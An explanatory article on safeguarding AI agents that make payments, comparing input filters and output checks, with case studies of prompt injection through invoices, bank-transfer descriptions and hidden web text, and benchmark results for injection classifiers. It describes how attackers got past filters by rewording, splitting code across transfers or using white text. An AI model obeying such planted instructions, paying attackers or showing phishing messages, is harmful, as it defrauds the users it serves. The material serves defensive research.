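# Screening the inputs and verifying the outputs of AI agents that handle transactions

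## An agent that handles money and the two places to check it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools. The model produces only text. When that text contains a request to use a tool, a program around the model runs the tool and returns the result as more text. This repeats until the task ends. A tool may search the web, open a file, or send a payment. An agent that can send payments can lose its user's money, either through its own mistake or because somebody has tricked it.

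These systems use two kinds of safeguard. An input filter examines text before the model reads it and blocks, removes or masks part of it. An output check examines the model's proposed action or conclusion before it takes effect.

Companies began giving agents the authority to spend money in 2026. In August the financial technology company Mercury launched payment cards for agents. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026) reported that an agent can use one to complete a purchase without anyone's approval. Mercury's customer help page, *Agent cards*, adds that the agent can fetch the card number and security code by itself, but only a person can create a card or raise its limit. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), published on 13 November, announced a product with tighter controls. Agents pay without seeing the user's card details, and every purchase needs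 a security check. Users approve each purchase for now, but Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) reported that OpenAI expects them eventually to delegate purchases within set spending limits, categories or time periods.

The two products differ in autonomy. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agentic commerce (buying, selling and paying by agents), defines an autonomous financial agent as one that holds assets or payment credentials over time, plans and executes transactions independently, needs no human approval for each transaction, and deals with outside systems such as payment networks. An agent with a Mercury card seems to meet all four conditions. ChatGPT Wallet at its launch does not, because it needs human approval for each transaction. The survey also ranks agents from level 0, where the agent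 only gives advice, to level 3, where people set goals and constraints and leave the rest to the agent. Mercury's cards come closest to level 2, where the agent transacts freely within a policy and people review the results periodically.

### One invoice, from request to payment

Suppose an office manager wants to pay a supplier, Harlow Paper, which has sent an invoice for $1,840.00 with an account number ending in 4471. The payment goes through six steps.

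1. The manager asks the agent to pay the November invoice from Harlow Paper. The request joins the developer's standing instructions in the model's context, which is all the text the model has to go on when it produces its next words.
2. The model issues a request to open the invoice.
3. The tool returns the contents of the invoice: supplier, items, total, account number, due date and a free-text note. An input filter sits here, between the tool's result and the model's context.
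4. The model works out what to do. It matches the invoice to the request and picks out the payee, the account and the total.
5. The model issues a tool call, a structured request that makes software act: `send_payment(payee="Harlow Paper", account="...4471", amount=1840.00, currency="USD")`. An output check sits here, between the tool call and the bank.
6. The program passes the request to the bank, and the money leaves.

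Input screening covers invoices that can contain any text, while output verification checks the four named fields of the tool call, each of which ordinary software can compare with a record.

Commercial systems follow roughly this path. Ramp, which sells software for company spending, offers a service that takes invoices from an email inbox, extracts their details and reviews them against the customer's written policy. The service can turn a draft into a bill automatically, but the bill still goes to the customer's usual approvers. For eligible invoices, it then creates a virtual card for the exact amount and enters the card details in the supplier's payment portal on the due date.

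*GreyZone* (2026), a study of threats to agent applications, tested an attack on almost the same sequence. The application was a banking assistant in which a supervising agent passes work to specialized agents for accounts, transactions and payments. The researchers submitted an invoice with a note that tried to redirect the payment from the vendor to another person, then had the user ask the assistant to pay the bill. In one run the assistant fetched the invoice, selected the wrong payee and chose a payment method, then asked the user to confirm, as its standing instructions required. If the user had confirmed without checking the payee's name, the wrong person would have been paid. The confirmation step also depended on the model that the note had just misled, because it was an instruction to that model rather than separate code.

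### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

The attack in *GreyZone* is a prompt injection, which is text written to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts this with SQL injection, in which attackers type database commands into web forms and badly built sites run them. Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's values to the database separately, so the database can never interpret a value as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because the developer's instructions, the manager's request and the supplier's note all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence.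 David C concludes that developers may never be able to fix this weakness completely, and advises them to limit the damage an attack can do.

Developers label the parts of the sequence, for instance with tags that separate the user's words from a tool's results. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates such labels as useful practice but not a hard security boundary. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers an explanation. The researchers wrapped identical passages of neutral text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activity alone, which tag surrounded a passage. They then applied the classifier to text whose style and tag disagreed. Its results followed the style, so text that sounded like a user registered inside the model as a user's words even when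 the tag marked it as tool output. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was weakest and 70% of the time where it was strongest.

In the same experiments, plain, undisguised injections succeeded in at most 2% of attempts against all but one of the models tested. Ye and colleagues suspect that the models resist them by recognizing familiar attacks, which would leave them exposed to unfamiliar ones.

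An agent that makes payments can't disregard everything in a document except what the user asked about, because the user wants the document to guide the action. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which proposes a method for keeping agents within bounds, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to read a file and pay the electricity bill it describes. The payee's account, the amount of €156.90 and the payment reference all come from the file, and the payment is proper. The Harlow invoice also has to supply the account number. If a forger replaces that number and adds no instructions, an injection filter has nothing to detect. Only a comparison with another record of Harlow's account would expose the change.

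### Attacks from inside the conversation, attacks from outside, and honest mistakes

Injection is direct when the attacker talks to the model, for example by typing into a bank's chatbot. It is indirect when the text arrives in data that the agent reads while working for somebody else, such as an invoice, an email, a web page or, in the case of the Dutch bank bunq, a bank transfer. (Mao and colleagues instead classify instructions planted in market data and news feeds as "direct injection".) Indirect injection is the main worry for an agent that pays invoices, because the attacker only has to send an invoice and needs no access to the agent.

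Attackers have already put such text on the open web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security company Zscaler (covered by Mascellino, 2026), describes a site posing as documentation for a programming library. Its makers had packed it with keywords so that it ranked high in search results. Text invisible to human visitors presented a payment of about $3 as a routine step towards obtaining a licence key. Zscaler built an agent with browsing and payment tools and no spending limit, and ran it in a sandbox with no real money. Four of the 26 models it tried in this agent made the payment.

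It is unknown whether any agent outside the laboratory has paid. The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested, and Zscaler thinks the wallet may have been used in earlier attacks. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media, in *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, that the attackers may have deliberately chosen sums of $1 to $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within an agent's spending limit. If so, a limit like the one on a Mercury card would cap the total loss but still let each payment through. A rule about who may receive money would be more likely to stop the payments.

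Zscaler tested a second site, which impersonated the cryptocurrency service DeBank. Two models accepted the fake as genuine when they lacked the real site's address, but none did when the researchers supplied the real site for comparison.

An agent can also lose money without an attacker. On 20 February 2026, the developer Nick Pash gave an agent named Lobstar Wilde a cryptocurrency wallet containing $50,000, according to ForkLog. Two days later, a stranger on the social network X asked it for 4 SOL (the Solana network's currency), worth about $300. The agent sent 52.4 million units of a different token, worth around $250,000 on paper, according to DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens*. The cause remains uncertain. DEXTools points to a fault in the agent's session. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X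 Wallet*, reports that the agent sent 1,000 times the intended number of tokens, which would also fit a misplaced decimal point.

Mao and colleagues describe the general form of this failure, in which an agent may reason correctly about a transaction but encode it wrongly, for instance by botching a unit conversion. With the Harlow invoice, the agent might read a total given in cents as dollars and send $184,000. It might use the account number of another supplier with a similar name. It might also invent an exemption in the company's policy and conclude that invoices under $2,000 need no second signature. An input filter can't catch any of these errors, because the invoice is clean. An output check has to catch them, and it can do so without knowing whether an attack or a mistake caused them.

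### Two ways to check, and four ways to keep score

A deterministic check is run by ordinary code and always gives the same result for the same input. For the Harlow payment, the code might require that the payee be on an allowlist (a list of the only payees permitted), that the account match the one in the supplier file, and that the amount equal the invoice total. The check's reliability depends on the records it uses. If the code takes the invoice total from the model's reading of the invoice and the model misreads it, the payment amount will match the wrong total and pass.

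A model-based check uses a second language model or a trained classifier to make the judgement. It can weigh things that are hard to write as rules, such as whether a purchase fits what the user asked for. But it makes errors, and if it reads the attacker's text, that text can mislead it too.

David C recommends putting more effort into deterministic limits on what a system can do than into keeping malicious text away from the model, because attackers can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. Mao and colleagues similarly judge checking proposed actions against policy to be the "most robust single defense", though it adds delay. That delay hardly matters for an invoice due in two weeks. They rate input filtering as low-overhead but narrow, and warn that an aggressive filter might discard a genuine headline about a market "crash". They base these ratings on a reading of the literature and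 ran no head-to-head test.

Tests of these safeguards report four main quantities.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of real attacks that a filter flags | It flags 180 of 200 poisoned invoices: 90% |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless items that a filter or check wrongly flags | It flags 100 of 10,000 clean invoices: 1% |
| Attack success rate | Share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal | The agent pays the attacker in 5 of 100 attempts: 5% |
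| Utility | Share of legitimate tasks the agent completes with the safeguard in place | It pays 88 of 100 genuine invoices correctly: 88% |

Because most invoices are honest, even a 1% false positive rate can make most alarms false. If a company receives 10,000 clean invoices and 10 poisoned ones, the filter in the table would flag about 100 of the clean ones and 9 of the poisoned ones, so roughly 11 in every 12 alarms would be false.

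High utility does not show that an agent is safe. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes a banking test in which the user asks how much a past gift cost, and the transaction records contain a planted instruction to send money elsewhere. An undefended model, Llama-3.1-8B, completed the user's task and also followed the planted instruction. The test counts as a success for both utility and the attacker, and a user who looked only at the answer would not have noticed the attack.

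Detection rate measures one component, while attack success rate measures the whole system. If a filter misses 10% of attacks, the model follows 30% of those that get through, and an output check misses 20% of the resulting payments, then the attack success rate is 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.20, or 0.6%. Multiplying the rates assumes that the layers fail independently. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack after seeing how the defended system behaves and keeps wording that both gets past the filter and gets the model to comply, which undermines that assumption.

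## The bunq case: instructions hidden in a bank transfer

bunq is a Dutch bank that runs through an app and has about 20 million customers in Europe. Since December 2023 the app has included Finn, an assistant that answers questions about a customer's own accounts. Customers most often ask it how much they spent on groceries this month, according to bunq (2025). To answer, the assistant has to read the customer's transactions, and other people wrote some of the text in them.

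Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, described how an attacker could exploit this with a single bank transfer. Both write for Blue41, a security company that tested the assistant and worked with bunq on a fix.

1. The attacker sends €0.02 to a customer and writes instructions for the model in the transfer's description field.
2. The customer opens the app and asks the assistant to show recent transactions.
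3. The assistant fetches the records, including the two-cent transfer, and places them in the model's context.
4. The model follows the instructions in the description, and the assistant displays a phishing message that looks like a request from the bank to log in again.

No money left the account in this demonstration. A phishing message is meant to collect login details, which the attacker can use later. This one's advantages over a phishing email were that it appeared inside the bank's own app and could mention the customer's real transactions. At two cents per transfer, reaching 10,000 customers would cost €200, although the attacker would first need 10,000 account numbers.

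An output check on payments, like the one in the Harlow Paper example, would not have caught this attack, because the harmful output was a chat message.

### Who writes what the model reads

When the model answers the customer, its context holds text from several parties.

| Text in the context | Who decides what it contains | Room for an attacker's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The bank | None |
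| Question | The customer | None, unless someone tricks the customer |
| Date and transaction number | The bank's software | None |
| Amount | The payer | None, because it must be a number |
| Payer's name and account number | Usually the payer's bank, from its own records | Little |
| Description | The payer | A sentence or more of free text |

The transfer description is the weak point because payers can write what they like in it. This did little harm while banking software only stored the text and printed it on statements, but a language model reads it along with the rest of its input.

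How much text a payment can carry depends on where the payer banks. According to its developer documentation, bunq allows 9,000 characters, or several pages of text, in a payment between two bunq accounts, and 140 in a payment to an account elsewhere. Transfers through SEPA, the European system for payments in euros, have the same 140-character limit and permit only certain characters, as Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) explains.

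Those restrictions did not protect the bank in Positive Security's own test. The security firm tried the new assistant at its business bank, which it does not name, and found a way to run its own code in a customer's banking session. This is cross-site scripting, an old web attack in which a site displays an outsider's text and the browser runs it as part of the page. SEPA's character set excludes symbols that such code needs, so the testers disguised the code, split it across two one-cent transfers, and relied on the model to restore it. A traditional banking website would have displayed the disguised text unchanged.

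The demonstration was less conclusive than Blue41's. The testers were working on a live banking system and did not want to send many strange payments, so they repeated some of the instructions in the customer's question. The transfers alone might not have been enough. In a separate demonstration, they put the instructions in an invoice as white text on a white background, and the attack ran when the user uploaded the file and asked the assistant to add the payee named in it.

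### Why the filter caught one injection and missed another

bunq already had an input filter. Vissers and Van hamme report that it caught a crude injection with high confidence, but that a carefully written one was hard to tell from ordinary transaction data.

This kind of filter scores text by how closely it resembles an attack. Crude injections are easy to detect because they tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions or openly address it as an AI. Hardly any honest payer writes like that, so the filter can block such text with few false positives.

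The careful injection had no such marks. Legitimate descriptions also contain requests, order numbers and web addresses. For example, a landlord may ask a tenant to confirm receipt, or a shop may add the address of its returns page. A filter that blocked every description containing a request would also block many legitimate ones.

The filter also checked the description in isolation. The text became dangerous only when the assistant retrieved it, put it beside the customer's data and wrote an answer in the bank's name. Few readers would take an odd sentence about confirming an account on a paper statement for a message from the bank, but it is far more convincing when the bank's assistant restates it in an answer.

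Positive Security found a similar pattern. The safeguards at the bank it tested reacted more readily to a blunt command addressed to the AI than to text that gave the model an innocent-sounding reason to do the same thing. Both groups of testers, apparently working on different banks, got past the filters by changing the wording.

### Two remedies on the input side

Blue41 and bunq discussed four remedies, two of which change the model's input. One is to pass the model fewer untrusted fields, and the other is to separate data clearly from instructions.

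The model should receive only the fields a task needs. If a description never enters the context, its wording can't influence the model, so this works even against attacks nobody has thought of yet. Masking personal data is different because it hides a card number but can leave an instruction next to it intact.

How much data the software can leave out depends on the question. To answer the grocery question, it needs only the dates, amounts and merchant names of outgoing payments, so it can drop every incoming transfer, including the two-cent payment. Merchant names also come from outsiders, but a person can't set one just by sending a transfer.

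A request for recent transactions is harder to handle, because customers recognize many payments by their descriptions. The model still doesn't have to read them. It could return a list of transaction numbers, and ordinary code could then print each description straight from the bank's records. The customer would see the attacker's text as one odd line in a list.

Some questions do require the model to read descriptions. A customer might ask which friends have paid their share of a holiday, when one wrote "ski trip" and another wrote "thanks for the chalet!". A keyword search would miss one of them. The bank needs other protection for questions like this.

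bunq already limits what its assistant retrieves, but along different lines. Kleppe, in *How bunq handles 97% of support with Amazon Bedrock*, writes that Finn uses only data pertinent to the request. Benjamin Kleppe leads machine learning engineering at bunq. When a customer asks about recent transactions, however, the attacker's transfer is pertinent, because it is one of them. Selecting the relevant records does not remove the risky field from each record.

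Kleppe also told The Stack, a technology news site, about specialized sub-agents, one of which can search a customer's accounts for a missing payment and pass a short summary to the main model. Kleppe credits this design with better answers, lower costs and faster replies. It might also help security, since the main model no longer reads the raw records. But the sub-agent still reads them, and a planted instruction could influence its summary.

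The other input remedy, separating data from instructions, has a weaker record when it relies on labels alone. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a test of such labels, called delimiters, on two models from 2024. The paper also tested a sanitizer, which cleans a tool's output before the agent's model reads it.

| Safeguard | GPT-4o: attack success | GPT-4o: utility | Llama 3.3 70B: attack success | Llama 3.3 70B: utility |
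|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 68.8% | 62.6% | 96.4% |
| Delimiters | 73.6% | 71.2% | 52.8% | 92.6% |
| Sanitizer | 16.3% | 63.4% | 9.4% | 79.2% |

Delimiters did not help GPT-4o and helped Llama only modestly. The sanitizer stopped most attacks on both models, but Llama then completed far fewer legitimate tasks. Delimiters may work better on newer models, but a bank that can leave out the transfer description has little reason to rely on them.

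### Two remedies on the output side

The other two remedies deal with what the assistant produces: restricting outgoing links, and monitoring its behavior.

Vissers and Van hamme do not describe what the phishing message asked the customer to do next. It probably contained a link, since a fake login request has to send the customer's details somewhere. A deterministic check could remove any link whose address is not on the bank's allowlist. It would work however the attacker phrased the injection, because it examines only the address, but it would not stop a message that gave a phone number to call. Blue41 therefore recommends broader limits that also stop an assistant from freely asking for credentials or starting sensitive procedures.

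The bank in Positive Security's case fixed its problem on the output side. Its app began converting any code in the assistant's answers into plain characters, which the browser displayed without running. The bank reported the repair within three hours of acknowledging the problem. The fix blocked the code attack, but a misleading sentence is already plain text and would pass through unchanged.

Monitoring means recording how the assistant normally behaves and looking for departures from it. Blue41's examples of warning signs include an outside link in an answer, missing information that the assistant would usually show, and a call to an unexpected tool. Monitoring also covers some of the input, because it records which data the assistant retrieved. An alarm that only alerts the bank's staff may come too late, after the customer has read the message and typed in a password. To protect that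 customer, the monitor would have to check the answer before the customer could see it.

A bank can apply these output checks only if it controls the interface that displays the assistant's answers. In October 2026 the payments company Finom let customers connect their business accounts to Claude and ChatGPT. IT Finanzmagazin's *Finom lässt Claude und ChatGPT ins Geschäftskonto schauen* (2026) reported that the assistants can only read the accounts for now, and that the customer's chosen AI provider processes the data. Finom can still decide which fields to send, but Anthropic or OpenAI would presumably have to check the links in an answer.

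### How strong the evidence is

The bunq case shows that the attack was possible, but not how often it would have worked. Vissers and Van hamme describe a controlled demonstration without giving the success rate, the number of attempts or the name of the underlying model, and they do not suggest that criminals ever used the method. They write that Blue41 and bunq confirmed together that the fix worked, but do not specify which of the four remedies bunq adopted or how many new attacks the two companies tried against it. A retest with the same text would be weak evidence that the fix worked, because a change of wording had easily defeated the original filter.

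Blue41 also has a commercial interest in arguing that filters are insufficient, because it sells monitoring for AI agents. It displays bunq's name on its home page. Another version of the article calls the bank only "a leading European bank" and gives the transfer as €0.01 in a caption but €0.02 in the text. The discrepancy is trivial, but nobody outside the two companies has published a check of the details. Positive Security's findings make the central claim more believable, since they show planted text reaching a bank's assistant and getting past its filters.

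bunq does not appear to have published its own account of the test. The closest thing is a help page, bunq's *How does Finn safeguard my privacy?*, which describes how the assistant gets its data. When a customer starts a conversation, Finn creates a temporary overview of that customer's data and uses it to answer. The page promises that no customer's data will leak to another and warns that answers can be inaccurate. It does not mention that outsiders can write some of the data. Keeping customers' records apart would not have stopped this attack, because the attacker's text was properly part of the victim's own record.

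### If the assistant can also send payments

An attacker who targets a read-only assistant still has to deceive the customer, but tricking the model might be enough if the assistant can make payments.

bunq has been moving in that direction. In an undated interview with The Stack, Kleppe explained that an earlier version of Finn left out certain actions for safety. The bank has since built the assistant into its core banking software, where it can act in the customer's name and authenticate as the customer. Kleppe does not list the permitted actions. Anthropic's *bunq builds intelligent banking assistant Finn with Claude* describes a plan to let customers move €50 from their main account to savings by asking for it. A hijacked transfer of that kind would be a nuisance, but the money would stay with the customer. A payment to somebody else's account could be hard to recover.

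*IPIGuard* (2025) includes a simulated test of the more dangerous version, in which an agent with a payment tool reads a list of transactions, one of which contains an instruction to send money to an attacker. Its defense makes the model plan its tool calls before it reads any transaction. If the model later tries to make the attacker's payment, the software treats the attempt as a fake call and does not carry it out.

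The plan for answering the bunq customer's question would contain one step, fetching the transactions, and no text in a transaction description could add a payment to it. The protection is weaker when the user wants to make a payment. In the *IPIGuard* example, the user asks for a payment based on an earlier transaction, so the plan has to leave the recipient and the amount blank until the agent has read the record. A false record could still supply the wrong account number, as a forged Harlow invoice could.

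A bank can also check the specific details of a payment. *Banking Done Right* (2025) describes a bank's payment agent that extracts five fields from a customer's message: the recipient's name, bank, account identifier, amount and purpose. Code checks that the fields are valid, and the bank's systems then check the balance, apply transfer limits and screen for money laundering. The customer approves the payment in a separate review step. An attacker's account could well pass the automatic checks, since it may be valid and have no history of crime. The transfer limit would then cap the loss, but the customer would have to notice an unfamiliar name to stop the payment.

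The bank would also have to guard the list of approved payees. Positive Security's bank let its assistant add a payee on request. If a planted instruction can also make the assistant add a payee, the list gives little protection, because the attacker can get onto it before asking for the money.

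## How injection filters work and how often they err

The filter at bunq scored text by its resemblance to an attack. Filters can measure that resemblance in several ways, and the method affects which attacks they miss and how much legitimate text they flag. The simplest method compares the text with a list of patterns.

### Pattern rules

A pattern rule is a regular expression, which describes the strings to search for. One rule might match any verb meaning "disregard" within a few words of "instructions". The filter runs all its rules over a tool result, adds up the matches weighted by severity, and flags the text if the total passes a threshold. The process is fast and deterministic, and the operator can see which rule matched.

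*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested the rules of prompt-shield, an open-source filter, on 8,276 attacks from three public collections that weren't used to design it. The rules caught 63% of them. They caught about 92% of open attempts to override the model's instructions and about 99% of attempts to steal data, which often contain a web address or an account identifier. They caught only about 37% of subtle indirect injections, which read like ordinary requests. A note on the Harlow Paper invoice asking for payment to a new account would be a subtle injection. Its account number wouldn't mark it as an attack, because every legitimate invoice has one.

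False positive rates varied just as widely. The rules flagged 0.9% of NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts that contain typical attack words. They flagged 31.8% of the harmless items in AgentHarm, a collection of tasks for agents, where ordinary administrative requests triggered the rules.

### Small trained classifiers

A classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can flag an attack that uses none of the listed phrases. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, part of the toolkit described in *LlamaFirewall* (2025), is a classifier that can screen tool results. It has 86 million parameters, far fewer than the model that runs an agent.

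1. Software splits the result into segments of up to 512 tokens, less than a page of text.
2. The classifier gives each segment a score between 0 and 1. In the examples in Meta's documentation, Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a harmless greeting scores 0.001 and a blunt attack scores 1.000.
3. The software compares the highest score with a threshold.
4. If the score is above the threshold, the software replaces the text with a notice that it has withheld the content. The agent's model reads the notice instead.

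Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* classifier takes about a tenth of a second to process each segment on a data-center chip, according to its model card. Meta trained it on public collections of harmless and malicious text, plus attacks of its own, and added a training penalty meant to reduce false positives on unfamiliar text.

Meta also designed Prompt Guard 2 to flag only text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. The first version had a separate label for text that might make a model follow instructions by accident, but Meta dropped it as "too broad to be useful". Under the narrower definition, a polite note with a new account number isn't an attack, so a low score would be correct.

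ProtectAI and Deepset offer similar classifiers, both built on Microsoft's DeBERTa language model. Akinrele and Gowda (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* that a common fault of such classifiers is flagging harmless text because it contains a word like "ignore" or "system". The developers of PIGuard, another classifier, set out to correct this fault and published the NotInject prompts to measure it.

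### A language model as the filter

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a general-purpose language model to filter injections. In its example, a user asks an agent to make a payment based on the latest transaction, but an attacker has put an instruction in the transaction history.

1. Before the agent's model reads the history, software sends it to a second model and asks whether it contains an injection.
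2. If the answer is yes, the second model copies out the injected passage.
3. Ordinary code finds the passage in the original and deletes it. The copy may differ slightly in spacing or punctuation, so the code looks for the same words in the same order with anything in between.
4. The agent's model receives the cleaned history and carries on with the payment.

If the second model copies out two separate fragments, the loose search in the third step could make the code delete the legitimate text between them as well.

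In a 2025 test with GPT-4.1 as the second model, PromptArmor flagged 0.56% of clean tool results and missed 0.13% of injected ones. GPT-4o and o4-mini also kept both error rates below 1%, while the older GPT-3.5 flagged 11.24% of clean results and missed 15.74% of injected ones. The low error rates were surprising because researchers had generally thought that an off-the-shelf model couldn't do this job. However, the test used four well-known attack templates, so it mainly measured how well strong models recognize standard attacks.

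The results of a filter that uses a language model depend heavily on the wording of its prompt, at least when the model is small. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on the same texts with four different prompts, and its detection rate for indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93%. The prompt that reached 93% told the model to act as a security analyst, but with that prompt it also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one collection. A current model's results would probably vary less from prompt to prompt.

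*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) also uses a language model, but tests whether the tool result diverts the model instead of asking it to judge the text. The software tells the model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows, then attaches the tool result. If the model doesn't repeat the key, something in the tool result has probably diverted it. The researchers trained the model to be unusually easy to divert, which makes the test more sensitive. They acknowledge that the method works less well when the attacker wants the same task done with different data. A forged account number on an invoice is an attack of this kind, because the user and the forger both want the agent to pay an invoice.

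### Reading the model's internal activations

A fourth design looks at the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Each layer of the model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, that reflect the token and what came before it. Fomin took the 4,096 activations from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the input and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on them. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score:

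score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until attacks tend to score near 1 and harmless text near 0.

If the agent already runs on the model that the probe reads, the probe adds almost no computation. But the operator needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models as an online service do not provide. Fomin suggests running a small open model alongside the agent and reading its activations instead.

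### Choosing a threshold

Prompt Guard 2 and the probe both produce a score, so someone has to choose the threshold for flagging text. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. When Fomin raised the probe's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, its false positive rate fell from 6.8% to 3.7%, and its detection rate for indirect injections fell from 66.7% to 53.1%. A model that outputs only yes or no has no threshold to adjust, so the operator can only reword the question and test again.

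The best threshold also depends on the text. In Fomin's tests it ranged from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another. A company therefore can't rely on the supplier's setting and needs labelled samples of its own invoices to choose a threshold. The security company NeuralTrust set its classifier's threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on its validation data. It warns in the model card, *prompt-guard-oss-small*, that this rate may not hold in production.

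Many papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. A perfect filter has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Two filters with almost the same AUROC can catch very different shares of attacks at the same false positive rate. On Meta's English test, the first version of Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.987 and the second 0.998. At a 1% false positive rate, the first caught 21.2% of attacks and the second 97.5%.

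Plain accuracy is an even worse guide. If 10 tool results in 10,000 contain an injection, a filter that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate.

### What happens on unfamiliar text

Developers usually test a filter on held-out texts from the same datasets they trained it on. Fomin compared this with a harder test, using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 texts. The probe's AUROC was 0.996 under the usual test. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin trained the probe on 17 datasets and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each dataset.

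The drop probably occurred because the probe had partly learned to recognize datasets. Several datasets contained only attacks and several only harmless text, so recognizing the source was enough to give the right answer. A second classifier using the same activations identified which dataset a text came from 89% of the time. Fomin does not claim that this caused the whole drop, and none of seven standard remedies came close to eliminating it.

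The clearest example for a company is the Enron collection of ordinary business emails. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of these emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it included none. A company's own invoices are like the second case, because the filter's developers have presumably never seen them.

*MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results for filters on web pages. The researchers built software that automatically attacks web-browsing agents. It watches an agent at work, finds places on the page where an outsider could write, plants text there, and rewrites it until the agent acts on it. The researchers then tested nine filters on 817 page views with such injections and 109 without.

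DataSentinel caught 32.2% of the injected pages and flagged 5.5% of the clean ones. ProtectAI's second version caught 89.5% but also flagged 98.2% of the clean pages, so its alarms did not help identify injections. Prompt Guard 2 caught 3.4% and flagged 2.8%, hardly better than flagging pages at random. Llama Guard 4, a larger Meta model for detecting harmful content, caught 14.3% and flagged no clean pages, but with only 109 clean pages in the test, its actual false positive rate could be as high as about 3%. The 817 injected pages were made by combining 31 originals with 79 attack texts, so they are less varied than 817 separate pages would be.

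The attack software did not receive the filters' verdicts and adapted only to the agents, but the texts that worked on the agents also got past most of the filters.

Page length probably explains some of the false alarms. A filter with a 512-token window has to check a long page in pieces, and one flagged piece is enough to flag the page. If each piece has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a page of 20 pieces has a 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, chance of being wrongly flagged. For an invoice of one or two pieces, the chance is about 1% or 2%. Length can't explain all the false alarms, though, because Prompt Guard 2 has the same window and flagged few clean pages.

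The same filter can look excellent or useless depending on the test.

| Filter | Test | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | Meta, direct attacks | 97.5% | 1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Fomin, indirect injections | 37.3% | 0.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Syros and colleagues, web pages | 3.4% | 2.8% |
| ProtectAI | Shi and colleagues, simulated agents | 78.0% | 28.4% |
| ProtectAI | Fomin, indirect injections | 8.0% | 4.2% |
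| ProtectAI | Syros and colleagues, web pages | 89.5% | 98.2% |
| DataSentinel | Liu and colleagues, their own test | At least 93% | Near 0% |
| DataSentinel | Shi and colleagues, simulated agents | 51.2% | 0.1% |
| DataSentinel | Syros and colleagues, web pages | 32.2% | 5.5% |

The best results for Prompt Guard 2 and DataSentinel come from each filter's own developers. Developers train a filter for the attacks they have in mind and naturally test it on those, so they may not have chosen an easy test on purpose.

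### How many alarms are real

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tool results, 10 of which carry an injection. The true proportion for payment agents is unknown but probably small. Suppose also that the filter is Fomin's probe, which caught 68.2% of indirect injections at a false positive rate of 3.5% in a test on about 10,000 texts.

The probe would catch 6.8 of the 10 injections, or about 7. It would also flag 3.5% of the 9,990 clean results, which is about 350. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged result really contains an injection:

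(0.682 × 0.001) / (0.682 × 0.001 + 0.035 × 0.999) ≈ 0.019

The numerator is the share of all results that contain an injection and set off the alarm, and the denominator is the share that set off the alarm for any reason. About one alarm in 52 (2%) is real.

The same calculation for other filters, using the rates that Fomin measured for indirect injections, gives very different workloads.

| Filter | Detection rate | False positive rate | Injections caught, of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
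|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepset | Over 99.9% | 82.4% | 10 | 8,232 | 0.1% |
| ProtectAI | 8.0% | 4.2% | 0.8 | 420 | 0.2% |
| Activation probe | 68.2% | 3.5% | 6.8 | 350 | 1.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 37.3% | 0.4% | 3.7 | 40 | 8.5% |

Deepset's classifier catches nearly all injections, but nearly all its alarms are false because only one result in 1,000 was an injection. Fomin tested the Deepset and ProtectAI classifiers only at their standard settings, and they might have done better at another threshold. Prompt Guard 2 misses most injections but raises far fewer false alarms than the probe. When Fomin adjusted the probe to match Prompt Guard 2's 0.4% false positive rate, it caught only 20.5% of the injections, fewer than Prompt Guard 2 did, so Prompt Guard 2 is the better filter for an operator who can tolerate few false alarms.

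This problem is hard to see in a benchmark because so many of the texts are attacks. In Fomin's collection, 47% of the texts were malicious. With that mix, a probe that catches 68.2% of attacks and wrongly flags 3.5% of harmless texts would be right in about 95% of its alarms.

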